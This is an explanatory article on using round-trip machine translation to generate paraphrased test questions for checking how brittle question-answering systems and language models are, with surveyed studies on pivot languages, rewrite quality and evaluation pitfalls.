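# Round-trip machine translation as a paraphrase test for question-answering and other language systems

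## What round-trip translation is and why it is used to test language systems

Round-trip translation means translating a text into another language and then back into the original one. The result usually has the same content in somewhat different words. Testers can therefore take a question that a system answers correctly, translate it into German or French and back, and check whether the system still answers it correctly. The system under test may be a question-answering system, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or a general language model of the kind behind chatbots. The language in the middle is called the pivot language, and the text that comes back is called the rewrite. A rewrite that means the same as the original is a paraphrase. Most of the method's problems arise because some rewrites change the meaning.

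*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example of "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which was translated into German and came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." The round trip expanded the contraction, added "that", dropped the possessive, changed the spelling to American and replaced "instantly" with "immediately", but it kept the meaning.

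Many papers call round-trip translation "back-translation", which is confusing, because translation researchers use that word for a way of making training data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, wanted to improve an English-to-German system but had far more German text alone than German text paired with English. They machine-translated German sentences into English and trained the system on the resulting pairs, with the machine English as input and the original German as output. This raised the system's BLEU score, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, by about 3 points. A later study, *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), applies the method to hundreds of millions of sentences. Unlike round-trip translation, this method translates each sentence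 only once, and its purpose is to produce a better translation system.

### The logic of the test

A test item consists of a question, often with an accompanying passage, and a gold answer, which is the answer the dataset records as correct. If a rewritten question means the same as the original, the gold answer still holds, so testers can reuse it with the new question. A model that answers the original correctly but gets such a rewrite wrong has failed because of the wording alone. This fault in the model is called brittleness.

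Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, set out what any test of this kind requires. The tester turns an item (passage, question, answer) into a new item, which should stay close to the old one. The model's accuracy on the new items is meaningful only if a human would judge each new answer correct for its new question and passage. A round-trip test reuses the old answer, so the translation must preserve enough of the meaning for that answer to remain correct.

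Researchers who alter texts to make training data face the same problem. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) uses the term "label preservation" and, following an earlier survey, defines the "safety" of a method as the probability that an altered text keeps its correct label. Suppose the safety of a round trip is 96 percent, so that 4 rewrites in 100 have a different correct answer. A model that answers every rewritten question correctly would still lose four points when scored against the original answers. If a real model loses ten points on the same rewrites, as many as four of them may be due to the translation rather than the model.

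Jia and Liang also distinguish between oversensitive and overstable models, a distinction that determines what a round-trip test can find. An oversensitive model changes its answer when a harmless detail changes. In the classic example, from image recognition, noise too faint for a person to see can make a model misidentify a picture. An overstable model gives the same answer even when a detail that matters has changed. For example, it treats a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to a similar-looking one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881, although they state different facts.

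Paraphrasing is the natural way to test a language system for oversensitivity. Jia and Liang decided against it because "most edits to a sentence do actually change its meaning." They tested for overstability instead, by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage named John Elway, but the added sentence mentioned a Jeff Dean with jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a system that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean. The average score across sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In a milder version, with one added sentence picked at random, human readers lost only 3.4 points, so the items were mostly still fair.

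A round-trip test tests only for oversensitivity. A crude system that matches a few keywords and ignores the rest of the question can pass easily, as long as the keywords survive translation. When the translation changes the question's meaning, an overstable model gets the mark by repeating its old answer, while a model that responds to the new wording loses it. Bad translations can therefore favour the wrong model as well as make the results less reliable.

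Machine translation has improved so much since 2017 that testers today have less reason to fear garbled output than Jia and Liang had. Their warning still applies, though, because a fluent translation can drop a "not" and reverse the answer.

### Question-answering formats

The damage a rewrite can do depends partly on the form of the answer. In extractive question answering, the answer must be copied word for word from a given passage. The best-known example is SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), which Jia and Liang used. It contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Scorers usually report exact matches along with F1, a measure that gives partial credit. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the gold answer and the share of the gold answer's words that the model produced. If the gold answer is "John Elway"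 and the model returns "quarterback John Elway", the shares are two thirds and one, so F1 is 0.8. Rewriting the passage can easily cause errors in this format, because the exact words of the answer may no longer be there.

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a fixed list of options. Scoring is simple because the option labels stay the same when the question is reworded. However, a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and its answers can change between two wordings by chance.

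Free-answer questions let the model respond in its own words, so testers must decide whether "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy, the 35th president" are the same answer. They may write matching rules, pay people to read the answers, or use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two texts mean the same thing. Any of these methods can also make mistakes, and a scoring error looks just like a change in the model's performance.

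### How a machine translates

A neural translation system learns from parallel text, that is, sentences alongside their human translations. Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, describe the standard design of the time. An encoder turns the source sentence into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word in its context. A decoder then writes the translation word by word. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source sentence and on the words it has already written. An attention mechanism weights the source vectors, so that each new word draws mainly on the relevant part of the sentence. The probability of a whole translation Y of a source sentence X is the product of the steps:

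P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Later systems use a different kind of network, the transformer, and keep the word-by-word scheme.

The system still has to pick a sentence, and it cannot score every possible one. Greedy search, which requires the least computation, takes the most likely word at each step, but it can miss a more probable sentence. Suppose "It" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "This" has 0.4, but the best continuation after "It" has probability 0.4 and the best one after "This" has 0.9. Greedy search picks "It" and produces a sentence with probability 0.20, although starting with "This" would have given one with probability 0.36. Beam search avoids this by extending several partial translations at once and keeping the best few at each step. The number it keeps is called the beam size. When Sennrich and colleagues replaced greedy search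 with a beam of 12 in their German-to-English system, its BLEU score rose from 22.3 to 25.0.

A tester can also get more varied wording by having the system draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities, but this causes more mistakes. Another option is to use a general language model instead of a dedicated translator. It generates text by the same next-word procedure, but the tester can instruct it to leave names alone or to keep a question as a question. Such a model may also tidy up an awkward sentence that the tester wanted to keep awkward.

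### From questionnaires to paraphrases

Survey researchers used round-trip translation long before machines could do it. A psychologist who does not know Korean but has an English questionnaire for Korean respondents can hire one bilingual to translate it and a second, who has not seen the English, to translate it back. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) tested this method experimentally. Ninety-four bilinguals at the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translated or back-translated six essays, and Brislin tried out five criteria for deciding whether two versions were equivalent.

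Round-trip translation was already in use by 1963. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes a survey in Laos that year whose organiser could find nobody to translate from English into Lao, and so had the questions translated through Thai in both directions. Some questions came back so changed that the organiser revised the English originals.

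Brislin saw that a match between the original and the back-translated text is weaker evidence of a good translation than it seems. According to Coulthard, a medical translator, Brislin had three worries. Both translators might habitually pair the same inexact words, such as "amigo" and "friend". The second translator might make sense of a poor translation. Or the first might keep English grammar throughout, making the translation easy to reverse but useless to anyone who reads only the other language. Coulthard goes further and argues that nobody has ever demonstrated the value of the procedure. Back-translation nevertheless became almost obligatory for health questionnaires.

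When free translation websites arrived, their users reinvented round-trip translation as a check on quality. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, explains why it misleads them. A bad result does not show which of the two translations failed. For example, "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." A good result can hide a bad translation, as when "Tit for tat" became the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat" (the first word means a small bird) and came back as a perfect "tit for tat". Even two skilled human translators would not reproduce the original word for word. Somers also ran four texts of about 100 sentences through five online systems. Across the twenty cases, the BLEU scores of the outward translations and the round trips were essentially uncorrelated (−0.04).

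Somers cautioned that BLEU rewards shared words whether or not the sentence makes sense. This mattered when Moon and colleagues scored round trips by shared word sequences, which ranked the sentence about students' behaviour 1,947th of 1,997. They also tried measures that compare meaning, and one of these raised the average correlation between round-trip scores and human ratings of the translation systems from 0.22 to 0.65 for translation from English into eight languages. This partly rehabilitates round-trip translation as a test of translation systems, though the correlation for Chinese was still only 0.07.

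These objections carry different weight when round-trip translation is used as a paraphrase test. Nobody reads the Portuguese, so a nonsensical pivot sentence does no harm if the English that comes back is sound. "Tit for tat" is a failure here only because it comes back unchanged and so tests nothing. The garbled home-page sentence is the dangerous case. The complaint that a round trip never returns the same words does not apply, because the tester wants different words.

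The first researchers to use this, Bannard and Callison-Burch, worked with phrases. In *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora* (2005), they looked up how English phrases had been translated in the German version of the European Parliament's proceedings, then found other English phrases that the same German words had translated. For example, "under control" led to "unter kontrolle", which led to "in check". They did this for 46 phrases, put the top candidates into real sentences and had two native speakers judge them. With hand-corrected links between the two languages, 84.7 percent of the substitutions kept the meaning and 74.9 percent were also grammatical. With automatic links, the figures were 64.5 and 48.9 percent. Even the hand-corrected links produced some obvious errors further down the list, such as "very unclear" for "crystal clear".

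Neural translation made it possible to paraphrase whole sentences in context. Mallinson and colleagues translated English into French, German or Czech and back. They noted that this is convenient because existing systems need no extra training, but that the translation back uses only the pivot sentence, so any information missing from that sentence is lost. To address this, they combined several pivot sentences. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings of paraphrase pairs, compared with 0.41 for an earlier method based on phrase tables. Because the method was convenient, people soon began using it to find faults in question-answering models.

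The largest paraphrase dataset of this period, *ParaNMT-50M* (Wieting and Gimpel, 2017), was made with only half a round trip. Wieting and Gimpel took sentences that already existed in both Czech and English, machine-translated the Czech into English, and paired each result with the existing English sentence. This produced more than 50 million pairs and took over 10,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Some pairs are close, such as "greetings, all!" and "hello everyone!" Others are looser, such as "so, what's half an hour?" and "half an hour won't kill you." The looser pairs may be good enough for training a paraphrase model, but a test question whose meaning changed that much would be a different question.

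Wieting and Gimpel estimated that about 30 million of the pairs were strong paraphrases. They had two experts grade samples from five bands of an automatic similarity score, and the share of strong paraphrases ran from 2 percent in the lowest band to 86 percent in the highest. Fluency barely varied, and even in the lowest band 94 percent of the machine translations had no grammatical errors. Many of the bad pairs in that band came from mismatched sentences in the original collection, an error that cannot occur in a true round trip. Still, the grades show that a tester cannot identify faithful rewrites by checking whether they read well.

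## How translating out and back rewrites a sentence

### The probability of a rewrite

Call the original sentence x, its translation into the pivot language z, and the sentence that comes back x′. Most sentences have many acceptable translations, and a translation system gives each one a probability, P(z | x). Each translation in turn has many possible returns, with probabilities P(x′ | z). The chance of getting one particular rewrite is the sum over all the routes that lead to it:

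P(x′ | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(x′ | z)

Strictly, the last factor should be P(x′ | z, x). The x drops out because the second translation system doesn't receive it as input, so the system can't use it to resolve an ambiguity in the pivot sentence. *ParaAMR* (Huang, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Czech-English dataset ParaNMT, in which "approve this price" became "accept this award" because the Czech word "cena" means both "price" and "prize".

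Testers can't add up the probabilities for every possible pivot sentence, so they approximate the total. The simplest method is to keep only the most probable translation, then take the most probable translation of that back into the original language. This takes two runs of ordinary translation software, but the rewrite then depends on one pivot sentence and may not be the one with the highest total probability across all pivots.

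A wider search keeps the n best pivot sentences and the m best returns from each, giving n × m candidates that the tester can rank using the scores of both systems. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes this search for translation through an intermediate language. Drawing words at random can add considerably more mistakes. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) used one dedicated translation system to translate into 54 languages and regional variants. Its average error score, from 0 (best) to 25, was 6.9 with beam search and 13.3 with random draws.

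Mallinson and colleagues merged their pivot sentences while the rewrite was still being written. At each step their system works out the next-word probabilities from each of K pivot sentences separately, then takes a weighted average:

P(next word w) = Σ_k λ_k × P(w | words so far, z_k)

The weight λ_k is the probability of pivot sentence z_k, scaled so that the weights add up to one. The method differs slightly from the sum over routes given above because it averages at every word rather than over whole sentences. Averaging lets the other translations outweigh a bad one. The correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.34 with single pivot sentences, compared with 0.53 for the best merged version. The method can also average predictions from several pivot languages, but this did slightly worse than one language at generating rewrites.

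### One question through Japanese

Take an invented question: "Which engineer designed the bridge that collapsed in 1940?" Japanese puts the verb at the end and places a describing clause before its noun. Two natural translations, with word-for-word glosses, are:

- **A:** *Dono gishi ga 1940-nen ni hōkai shita hashi o sekkei shimashita ka* ("which engineer 1940-in collapsed bridge designed?")
- **B:** *1940-nen ni hōkai shita hashi o sekkei shita no wa dono gishi desu ka* ("1940-in collapsed bridge designed one, which engineer is?")

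Suppose that A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. The other probabilities in the table are invented too.

| What comes back | Change | P from A | P from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which engineer designed the bridge that collapsed in 1940? | none | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Which engineer designed the bridge that fell down in 1940? | lexical | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Who was the engineer who designed the bridge that collapsed in 1940? | structural | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
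| Anything else | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A lexical change replaces words but keeps the sentence's construction, as "fell down" does here. A structural change alters how the parts fit together. In the third row, the question has a new main clause ("Who was the engineer"), and the old one has become a description of the engineer.

The Japanese word order doesn't carry over into the English in either case. "The in 1940 collapsed bridge designed" is ungrammatical in English, so the second system has to restore English word order, and the most likely translation of A is the original question. The structure of sentence B does carry over, because English has an equivalent that the second system can copy.

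A tester who keeps only A and discards the unchanged question will get "fell down" (0.3, against 0.1 for the restructured question). Across both pivot sentences, however, the restructured question is more likely (0.30 against 0.22). So a search that stops at the single best translation can return a synonym where a wider search would return a new construction.

Round-trip translation can change a question's wording or its structure. In Mallinson and colleagues' output, "What is a beverage that starts with the letter p?" became "What is a drink that begins with the letter p?", where only the words changed. "How many calories in a handful of strawberries?" became "The number of calories in a handful of strawberries", which has a different structure and is no longer a question. Dong, Mallinson and colleagues (2017) used the same merging method with German in *Learning to Paraphrase for Question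 Answering*. In one question, the method changed "the zip code of the largest car manufacturer" to "the postal code of the biggest automobile manufacturer", keeping the construction intact. A different method, which applies rules learned from questions that users of a website had marked as equivalent, restructured the phrase to "the largest car manufacturer's postal code".

### Is the result a structural paraphrase?

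Papers that use round-trip translation often say that it varies syntax as well as vocabulary. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written Hindi, describes the outcome as "lexical, syntactic, and stylistic variations" with roughly the same meaning. All three kinds of variation do occur, but the measured syntactic change is smaller than such descriptions suggest.

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built a system that takes a sentence and the structure its paraphrase should have. They described each structure with a template, the top two levels of the tree that a grammar parser produces for a sentence. The template for "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. For comparison, they translated sentences into Czech and back with a neural translator of the time.

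Of the round-trip rewrites, 28.7 percent had the same template as the input. Iyyer and colleagues concluded that the rewrites "tend to be syntactically very similar" to the originals, even though 71.3 percent had a different template, because they counted only exact matches. They call this test harsh, since many sentences that fail it differ by a single constituent, which can be just an added comma. At least 28.7 percent of the rewrites therefore kept their overall structure, but the figure gives little information about how much the others changed.

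They base their stronger claim, that round trips mainly change words, on reading the output. In one film review "far more pleasurable" came back as "much more enjoyable", and in another "frailty" became "weakness". The controlled system instead turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

Huang and colleagues later used a graded measure, the number of edits needed to turn one sentence's parse tree into the other's. They compared ParaNMT with their own dataset, whose paraphrases were generated from a graph of each sentence's meaning after it was redrawn around a different central word. Over 193,869 shared source sentences, the average distance was 13.9 for ParaNMT and 22.1 for their dataset. They also tested ParaBank 2, whose makers had altered the translation search to vary the syntax. It scored 89 out of 100 for difference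 in wording, compared with 71 for ParaNMT, but its average distance was only 17.4. Translation seems to change a sentence's words much more readily than its structure.

Human readers saw a smaller gap when they rated 300 pairs from each dataset for structural difference on a scale of 1 to 3. ParaNMT averaged 1.78 and the graph-based paraphrases averaged 1.90. Comparing parse trees picks up many rearrangements that people hardly notice. But ParaNMT is only half a round trip, and a machine translating in both directions probably stays closer to the original than ParaNMT's paraphrases do.

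### Quality and broken predictions in the 2018 comparison

Iyyer and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate 100 pairs from each system. For the Czech round trip, 65.0 percent of ratings were "grammatical paraphrase", 17.3 percent "ungrammatical paraphrase" and 17.7 percent "no paraphrase". The corresponding figures for the controlled system, given templates, were 62.3, 19.3 and 18.3 percent, so the extra restructuring barely lowered quality.

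The 17.7 percent figure applies only to the pairs the researchers selected, so it is not a general rate at which round trips lose the meaning. The researchers had already discarded rewrites that shared too few words with the original or scored low on an automatic similarity measure, which would make the figure too low. They had also kept only pairs whose templates differed, which could make it too high, because restructured sentences may well go wrong more often than sentences with a swapped synonym.

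The next experiment resembles a round-trip test more closely. The researchers used two trained classifiers, one that judged whether a film review was positive or negative and one that judged how two sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. For each item, they produced either the ten most probable round-trip rewrites or ten controlled paraphrases with randomly chosen templates. An item counted as broken if the classifier had judged the original correctly but got at least one of the rewrites wrong.

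Workers then labelled 100 of the rewrites that had fooled the classifier, without regard to the old label. The validity column gives the share whose original label still held. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how many rewrites fooled the classifier without changing the right answer.

| Task | Rewriting method | Items broken | Validity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Czech round trip | 20.2% | 68.1% | 13.8% |
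| Film reviews | Syntax-controlled | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32.2% |
| Sentence pairs | Czech round trip | 20.4% | 81.0% | 16.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Syntax-controlled | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26.3% |

On film reviews, nearly a third of the apparent failures under round-trip translation involved paraphrases that no longer matched their original labels. On the sentence pairs, which are short and simple, round-trip translation had slightly higher validity than the controlled system. After adjusting for validity, the controlled paraphrases still caused many more failures on both tasks.

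Some of that advantage may come from variety rather than syntax. Ten random templates produce ten different sentences, while the ten most probable translations tend to be nearly identical. The researchers also tried a search that favors more varied translations, but workers judged that 49 percent of its output was not a paraphrase. One failure among the ten rewrites was enough to count an item as broken, so a test with a single rewrite per question should break a smaller share of items.

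This 2018 system was a recurrent network, a design machine translation has since abandoned, and it was tested on classifiers of the same age. The percentages do not carry over to current models, but the finding that swapping a few words can make a classifier fail does. These swaps left the sentence structure almost unchanged and still broke a fifth of the items. That count was made before anyone checked whether the new words were fair substitutes.

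### The pull towards common wording

The new words tend to be the translation system's likelier choices rather than a random selection of synonyms. Suppose human translators render some pivot phrase as "put at risk" six times in ten and as "endanger" four times in ten. A system that has learned these proportions perfectly, and then picks the likelier phrase, will write "put at risk" every time. A mild preference in the training data thus becomes a near-absolute one in the output, and a round trip applies this effect twice. *Machine Translationese* (2021) calls this kind of effect algorithmic bias.

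In *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext*, Wieting, Mallinson and Gimpel (2017) machine-translated the Czech, French and German halves of ten collections of parallel text into English and compared the output with the original English halves. In every collection, the machine English was more repetitive and had lower entropy, meaning that its words and three-word sequences were more predictable. The translation turned "endangering our freedom" into "our freedom was put at risk", but a hotel review that had called the room comfortable and the staff helpful came back with "very nice" three times.

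Translation models no longer produce stuttering output like that, but they still pull sentences toward common wording strongly enough to be useful. Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, trained translation models on more than a billion sentence pairs and used round trips through Chinese and German to strip the style from Shakespearean English, medical prose and other distinctive writing. They chose translation because it keeps the content "while regressing toward generic phrasing". They then trained language models to put the style back.

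Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, used the same effect to test their suspicion that recent language models overuse constructions that are hard to read. They collected chat replies, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models, then translated each sentence separately into Japanese and back with NLLB-200, an open translation system. They reasoned that if a construction became rarer after the round trip, it came from the model's way of writing and the content had not required it.

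For most of the recent models, several habits did become rarer:

- word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection
- nouns pressed into service as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail"
- relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate"

Relative clauses with "that" became more common, so the round trip was restoring the optional word. The essays changed less overall, and the distance between grammatically linked words in them did not shrink.

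A translator will flatten unusual wording whoever wrote it, so part of each drop comes from the translator rather than the model's habits. The differences between models are better evidence of those habits. The same procedure changed the word-pair measures only a little for older Llama models, whose writing was plainer to begin with, but a lot for the recent ones. For testers, this means that the size of the rewrite depends on the starting text. A plainly worded question may come back almost unchanged, while a quirky one will change a good deal, always toward plainer wording.

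That direction can help the model under test. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) took film reviews in which automatic attacks had altered individual words or letters to make a classifier misjudge them, and translated the reviews into Spanish, German and French and back. On average, over 66 percent of the altered reviews no longer fooled the classifier after a round trip through at least one of the three languages, because translation had removed the odd wording.

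A round-trip test can therefore miss a model's weakness on rare or awkward wording, because the rewrites contain less of it than the originals. Accuracy might even go up, but that would only show that the model can handle more ordinary phrasing, not new phrasing in general.

### When the structure changes and when it stays

A short question with one main clause usually comes back with the same structure. The first system translates it literally, and the second translates it literally back into English, perhaps with a synonym or two. The structure changes only if one of the two translations departs from its source.

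*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) contrasts two Swedish translations of "take a picture of yourself looking into the camera". The literal one copies the participle "looking", while the idiomatic one uses a clause that means "when you look at the camera". Translated back into English, the literal version would most likely restore the original construction. The idiomatic version would produce a clause with "when", which gives the tester a more varied rewrite.

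How often this happens depends on how literal the translator is, and that has been changing. Marmonier and colleagues scored literalness with an index that includes the similarity of word-class sequences and of grammatical relations. Across their 54 languages and variants, human translations were less literal than those of every machine they tested, including six language models, but the recent language models had narrowed the gap considerably. When the language models revised their own translations several times, each revision moved further from the source. The study covered translation in only one direction, so it does not establish that round trips now restructure more sentences than they did in 2018. It does give a reason to expect that they do, and to avoid quoting the 28.7 percent as though it described a current system.

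Clark and colleagues' checks contain a hint of the same thing. NLLB-200, a dedicated translator, returned more than one sentence for 2.4 percent of the sentences it translated through Japanese. TranslateGemma, a newer translator built on a language model, did so for 14.1 percent, but for only 3.0 percent when the pivot was Russian. Splitting a sentence is a structural change, and it was common only when the newer translator was used with the more distant language.

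Long sentences give both translation steps more chances to depart from the source, and some departures change the meaning. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models on round trips, uses 14 of its 100 sentences to test structural complexity. It checks for nested clauses that come back flattened and hypothetical statements that lose the grammar marking them as hypothetical. "If she had signed, the sale would have gone through" implies that she did not sign. A rewrite that loses "had" and "would have" may be simpler to read but leave open whether she signed, and a question based on it could then have a different answer.

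## Choosing the pivot language and the translator

Testers can get more varied rewrites by choosing a pivot language that differs more from English, by translating through several languages in a row, or by accepting less likely translations. Each of these also makes the meaning more likely to change.

### Close and distant pivot languages

Federmann, Elachqar and Quirk (2019) measured this trade-off in *Multilingual Whispers*. They collected 500 English sentences from Reddit and Enron emails, favouring ones with slang, typos and run-on grammar. They obtained round trips through six languages from professional translators, from a neural translation system, and from editors who corrected that system's output. They also used the system to translate the sentences through Chinese and Japanese in succession.

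Annotators used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately each rewrite conveyed the original meaning. To measure variety, the researchers counted the word edits between the original and the rewrite, ignoring punctuation and very common words such as "the".

| Pivot | Meaning kept (0–100) | Edits per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| French | 71.5 | 3.68 |
| German | 70.9 | 3.80 |
| Russian | 68.7 | 4.47 |
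| Chinese | 61.6 | 5.70 |
| Japanese | 59.7 | 5.38 |
| Arabic | 58.3 | 4.96 |
| Japanese, then Chinese | 43.5 | 5.95 |
| Chinese, then Japanese | 40.6 | 6.42 |

Pivoting through Chinese instead of French added two edits per sentence and lowered meaning preservation by ten points. Chinese did better than Japanese and Arabic on both measures, so some distant pivots are worse than others.

Even crowd workers who reworded the sentences directly in English, changing about one word per sentence, scored only 87.1, so the ratings should not be read as success rates. The edit counts in the single-language rows combine all three methods. Professional translators made 6.0 edits per sentence and the machine made 3.6, with similar scores for meaning (63.1 and 64.6), so a tester who uses only a machine should expect less variety than the table shows. Some of the edits were also errors, as when "Material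 Design", the name of Google's design system, came back as "hardware design".

Translation systems have improved since 2019, so the ranking of the languages is probably a better guide today than the scores. Clark and colleagues relied on that ranking when they chose Japanese for their 2026 study, because Federmann and colleagues had found that pivots unrelated to English tend to give more diverse paraphrases.

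Ciolino, Noever and Kalin (2021), in *Back Translation Survey for Improving Text Augmentation*, compared far more languages. They sent 1,000 English tweets through each of the 108 languages that Google Translate then supported, and measured how much of the wording survived using BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100. Tweets sent through Danish (47.8) and Frisian (47.2), both close relatives of English, stayed closest to the originals, while Tatar (5.2), Kyrgyz (9.7) and Malayalam (10.7) changed them most. Kinship with English doesn't fully explain the ranking, since Tagalog, an unrelated language, came third with 46.2.

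Nobody checked whether these rewrites kept their meaning. The researchers did compare the texts using vector representations from six language models, and the Tatar rewrites were the furthest from the originals in four of them. But such vectors reflect wording as well as meaning, so the study doesn't show whether a BLEU score of 5 came from thorough rewording or from nonsense.

### Poorly resourced languages and chains of pivots

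Some languages have very little parallel text for training a translation system. Federmann and colleagues used only well-resourced pivots, so their results provide little evidence about how well these languages would work as pivots.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested current language models on round-trip translation in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. Their benchmark, Lost in Translation, contains 200 English texts. Most are passages that depend on features such as implication, politeness or the links between sentences, and others are academic abstracts or informal writing. A model translates each text through a chain of four languages and then back into English. There are eight chains, including Japanese–Korean–Chinese–Russian and Portuguese–Quechua–Spanish–Guarani.

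An LLM judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the result with the original. It deducts 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 25 for each critical error, and a text passes if it scores at least 80. In Skorobogat and colleagues' summary, open models score above 88 on well-resourced chains and below 50 on poorly resourced ones. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed for each of the four strongest models, of which only Gemini is closed.

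| Model | Well-resourced chains | Medium | Poorly resourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |

Even Gemini failed on four texts in ten when the chain included low-resource languages. Gemma passed 60 percent of texts on one of the two chains in that group and 4 percent on the other. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that a chain's results don't show which of its languages caused the failures.

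These figures are too pessimistic for an ordinary round trip in one respect, because every text goes through five translations instead of two. If each translation failed independently, GLM-5's 89.8 percent would correspond to about 98 percent per translation, or 96 percent for a round trip through one language. This conversion is rough because small errors can also add up to a fail.

The figures are too generous in another respect. If the penalties come off a starting score of 100, a text can contain four major errors and still pass, and a major error can change the meaning. In a test question, a single change of meaning may make the gold answer wrong.

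Translating through a chain of pivot languages adds variety but preserves meaning less well. In the 2019 study, machine translation through a single pivot averaged 3.6 edits and a meaning score of 64.6 across six pivots. Going through both Chinese and Japanese raised the edits to 6.2 but cut the score to 42.1. Part of that drop arises because Chinese and Japanese are harder than the average pivot, but the chains also scored far below either language on its own.

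Even the second translation in an ordinary round trip may lose some of the meaning. *ParaCotta* (2022) reports that on 100 Indonesian sentences, human ratings of similarity in meaning averaged 78.1 for round-trip rewrites and 83.5 for a model that paraphrased directly. It attributes the difference to translating twice.

Separate round trips through several languages are a better option, because errors made in one language don't pass into the next. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021) describes a paraphrasing tool that used 41 pivot languages, which were expected to bring more variety. The translator still needs to handle each added language well. *A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation* (2025) combines translations made through different pivots, and reports that favouring poorly resourced pivots for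 diversity did not improve the final translation.

### Dedicated translators and general language models

Testers can download a dedicated translation model such as NLLB-200, keep a copy and run it on the same questions years later. Its drawback is that, unlike a general language model, it can't follow instructions. Lost in Translation, for example, instructed its model to use natural, idiomatic language, to preserve meaning, tone and register, and not to add, omit or summarise anything.

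Such instructions seem to affect how a model treats awkward text. Skorobogat and colleagues wrote 60 extra texts with features that have traditionally caused trouble in round trips, including idioms, ambiguous words and sentences whose structure becomes clear only at the end. They read some of the output and found that the stronger models often carried clumsy or too literal wording from an intermediate translation into the next language instead of repairing it. They attribute this to the instruction to translate faithfully, but they did not report how often it happened or compare different prompts.

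This behaviour suits their purpose, because a model that repaired its own bad translations would hide them. In a paraphrase test, however, a clumsy pivot sentence can produce a clumsy English question, and a model that fails on that question has failed on odd English rather than on an ordinary rewording. Testers who use a general model should check a sample of the rewrites for awkward English, even when the meaning is intact.

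Averaged over all the models, 30.8 percent of the informal texts passed, compared with 61.5 percent of those testing basic logical meaning. Among the 60 extra texts, those built on idioms had the lowest pass rate, at 35.3 percent. Questions copied from a chat service will therefore probably be mistranslated more often than questions written for an exam, so they need a closer pivot language or a stronger translator.

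Letting the translator reason before it answers does not reliably help. On the well-resourced chains, reasoning raised GLM-5's pass rate from 81.0 to 89.8 percent but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's from 81.3 to 76.3 percent. A tester will learn more from trying the translator with and without reasoning on a few dozen questions than from a general rule.

Testers must also decide how much text to translate at a time. Clark and colleagues translated each sentence separately, so each original had an exact counterpart, but this removed the context of the surrounding sentences. An invented example is "Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with her husband. She won another in 1911." Japanese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so the second sentence, translated into Japanese and back on its own, could easily become "He won another in 1911."

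Translating both sentences together gives the system the information it needs. But a general model has more chances to drop or condense something in a longer text, and changes are harder to trace. Lost in Translation covers paragraphs and leaves whole documents to future work. A sensible compromise is to translate the smallest stretch of text that includes whatever its pronouns refer to. For most questions that is the whole question, and for a passage it is usually a paragraph.

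### When the translator and the tested model share a background

If a tester compares two models and uses one of them, or a closely related model, as the translator, the rewrites will be in wording that this model might have produced itself. It may therefore perform better on them than the other model and seem less brittle, even if the translation is flawless.

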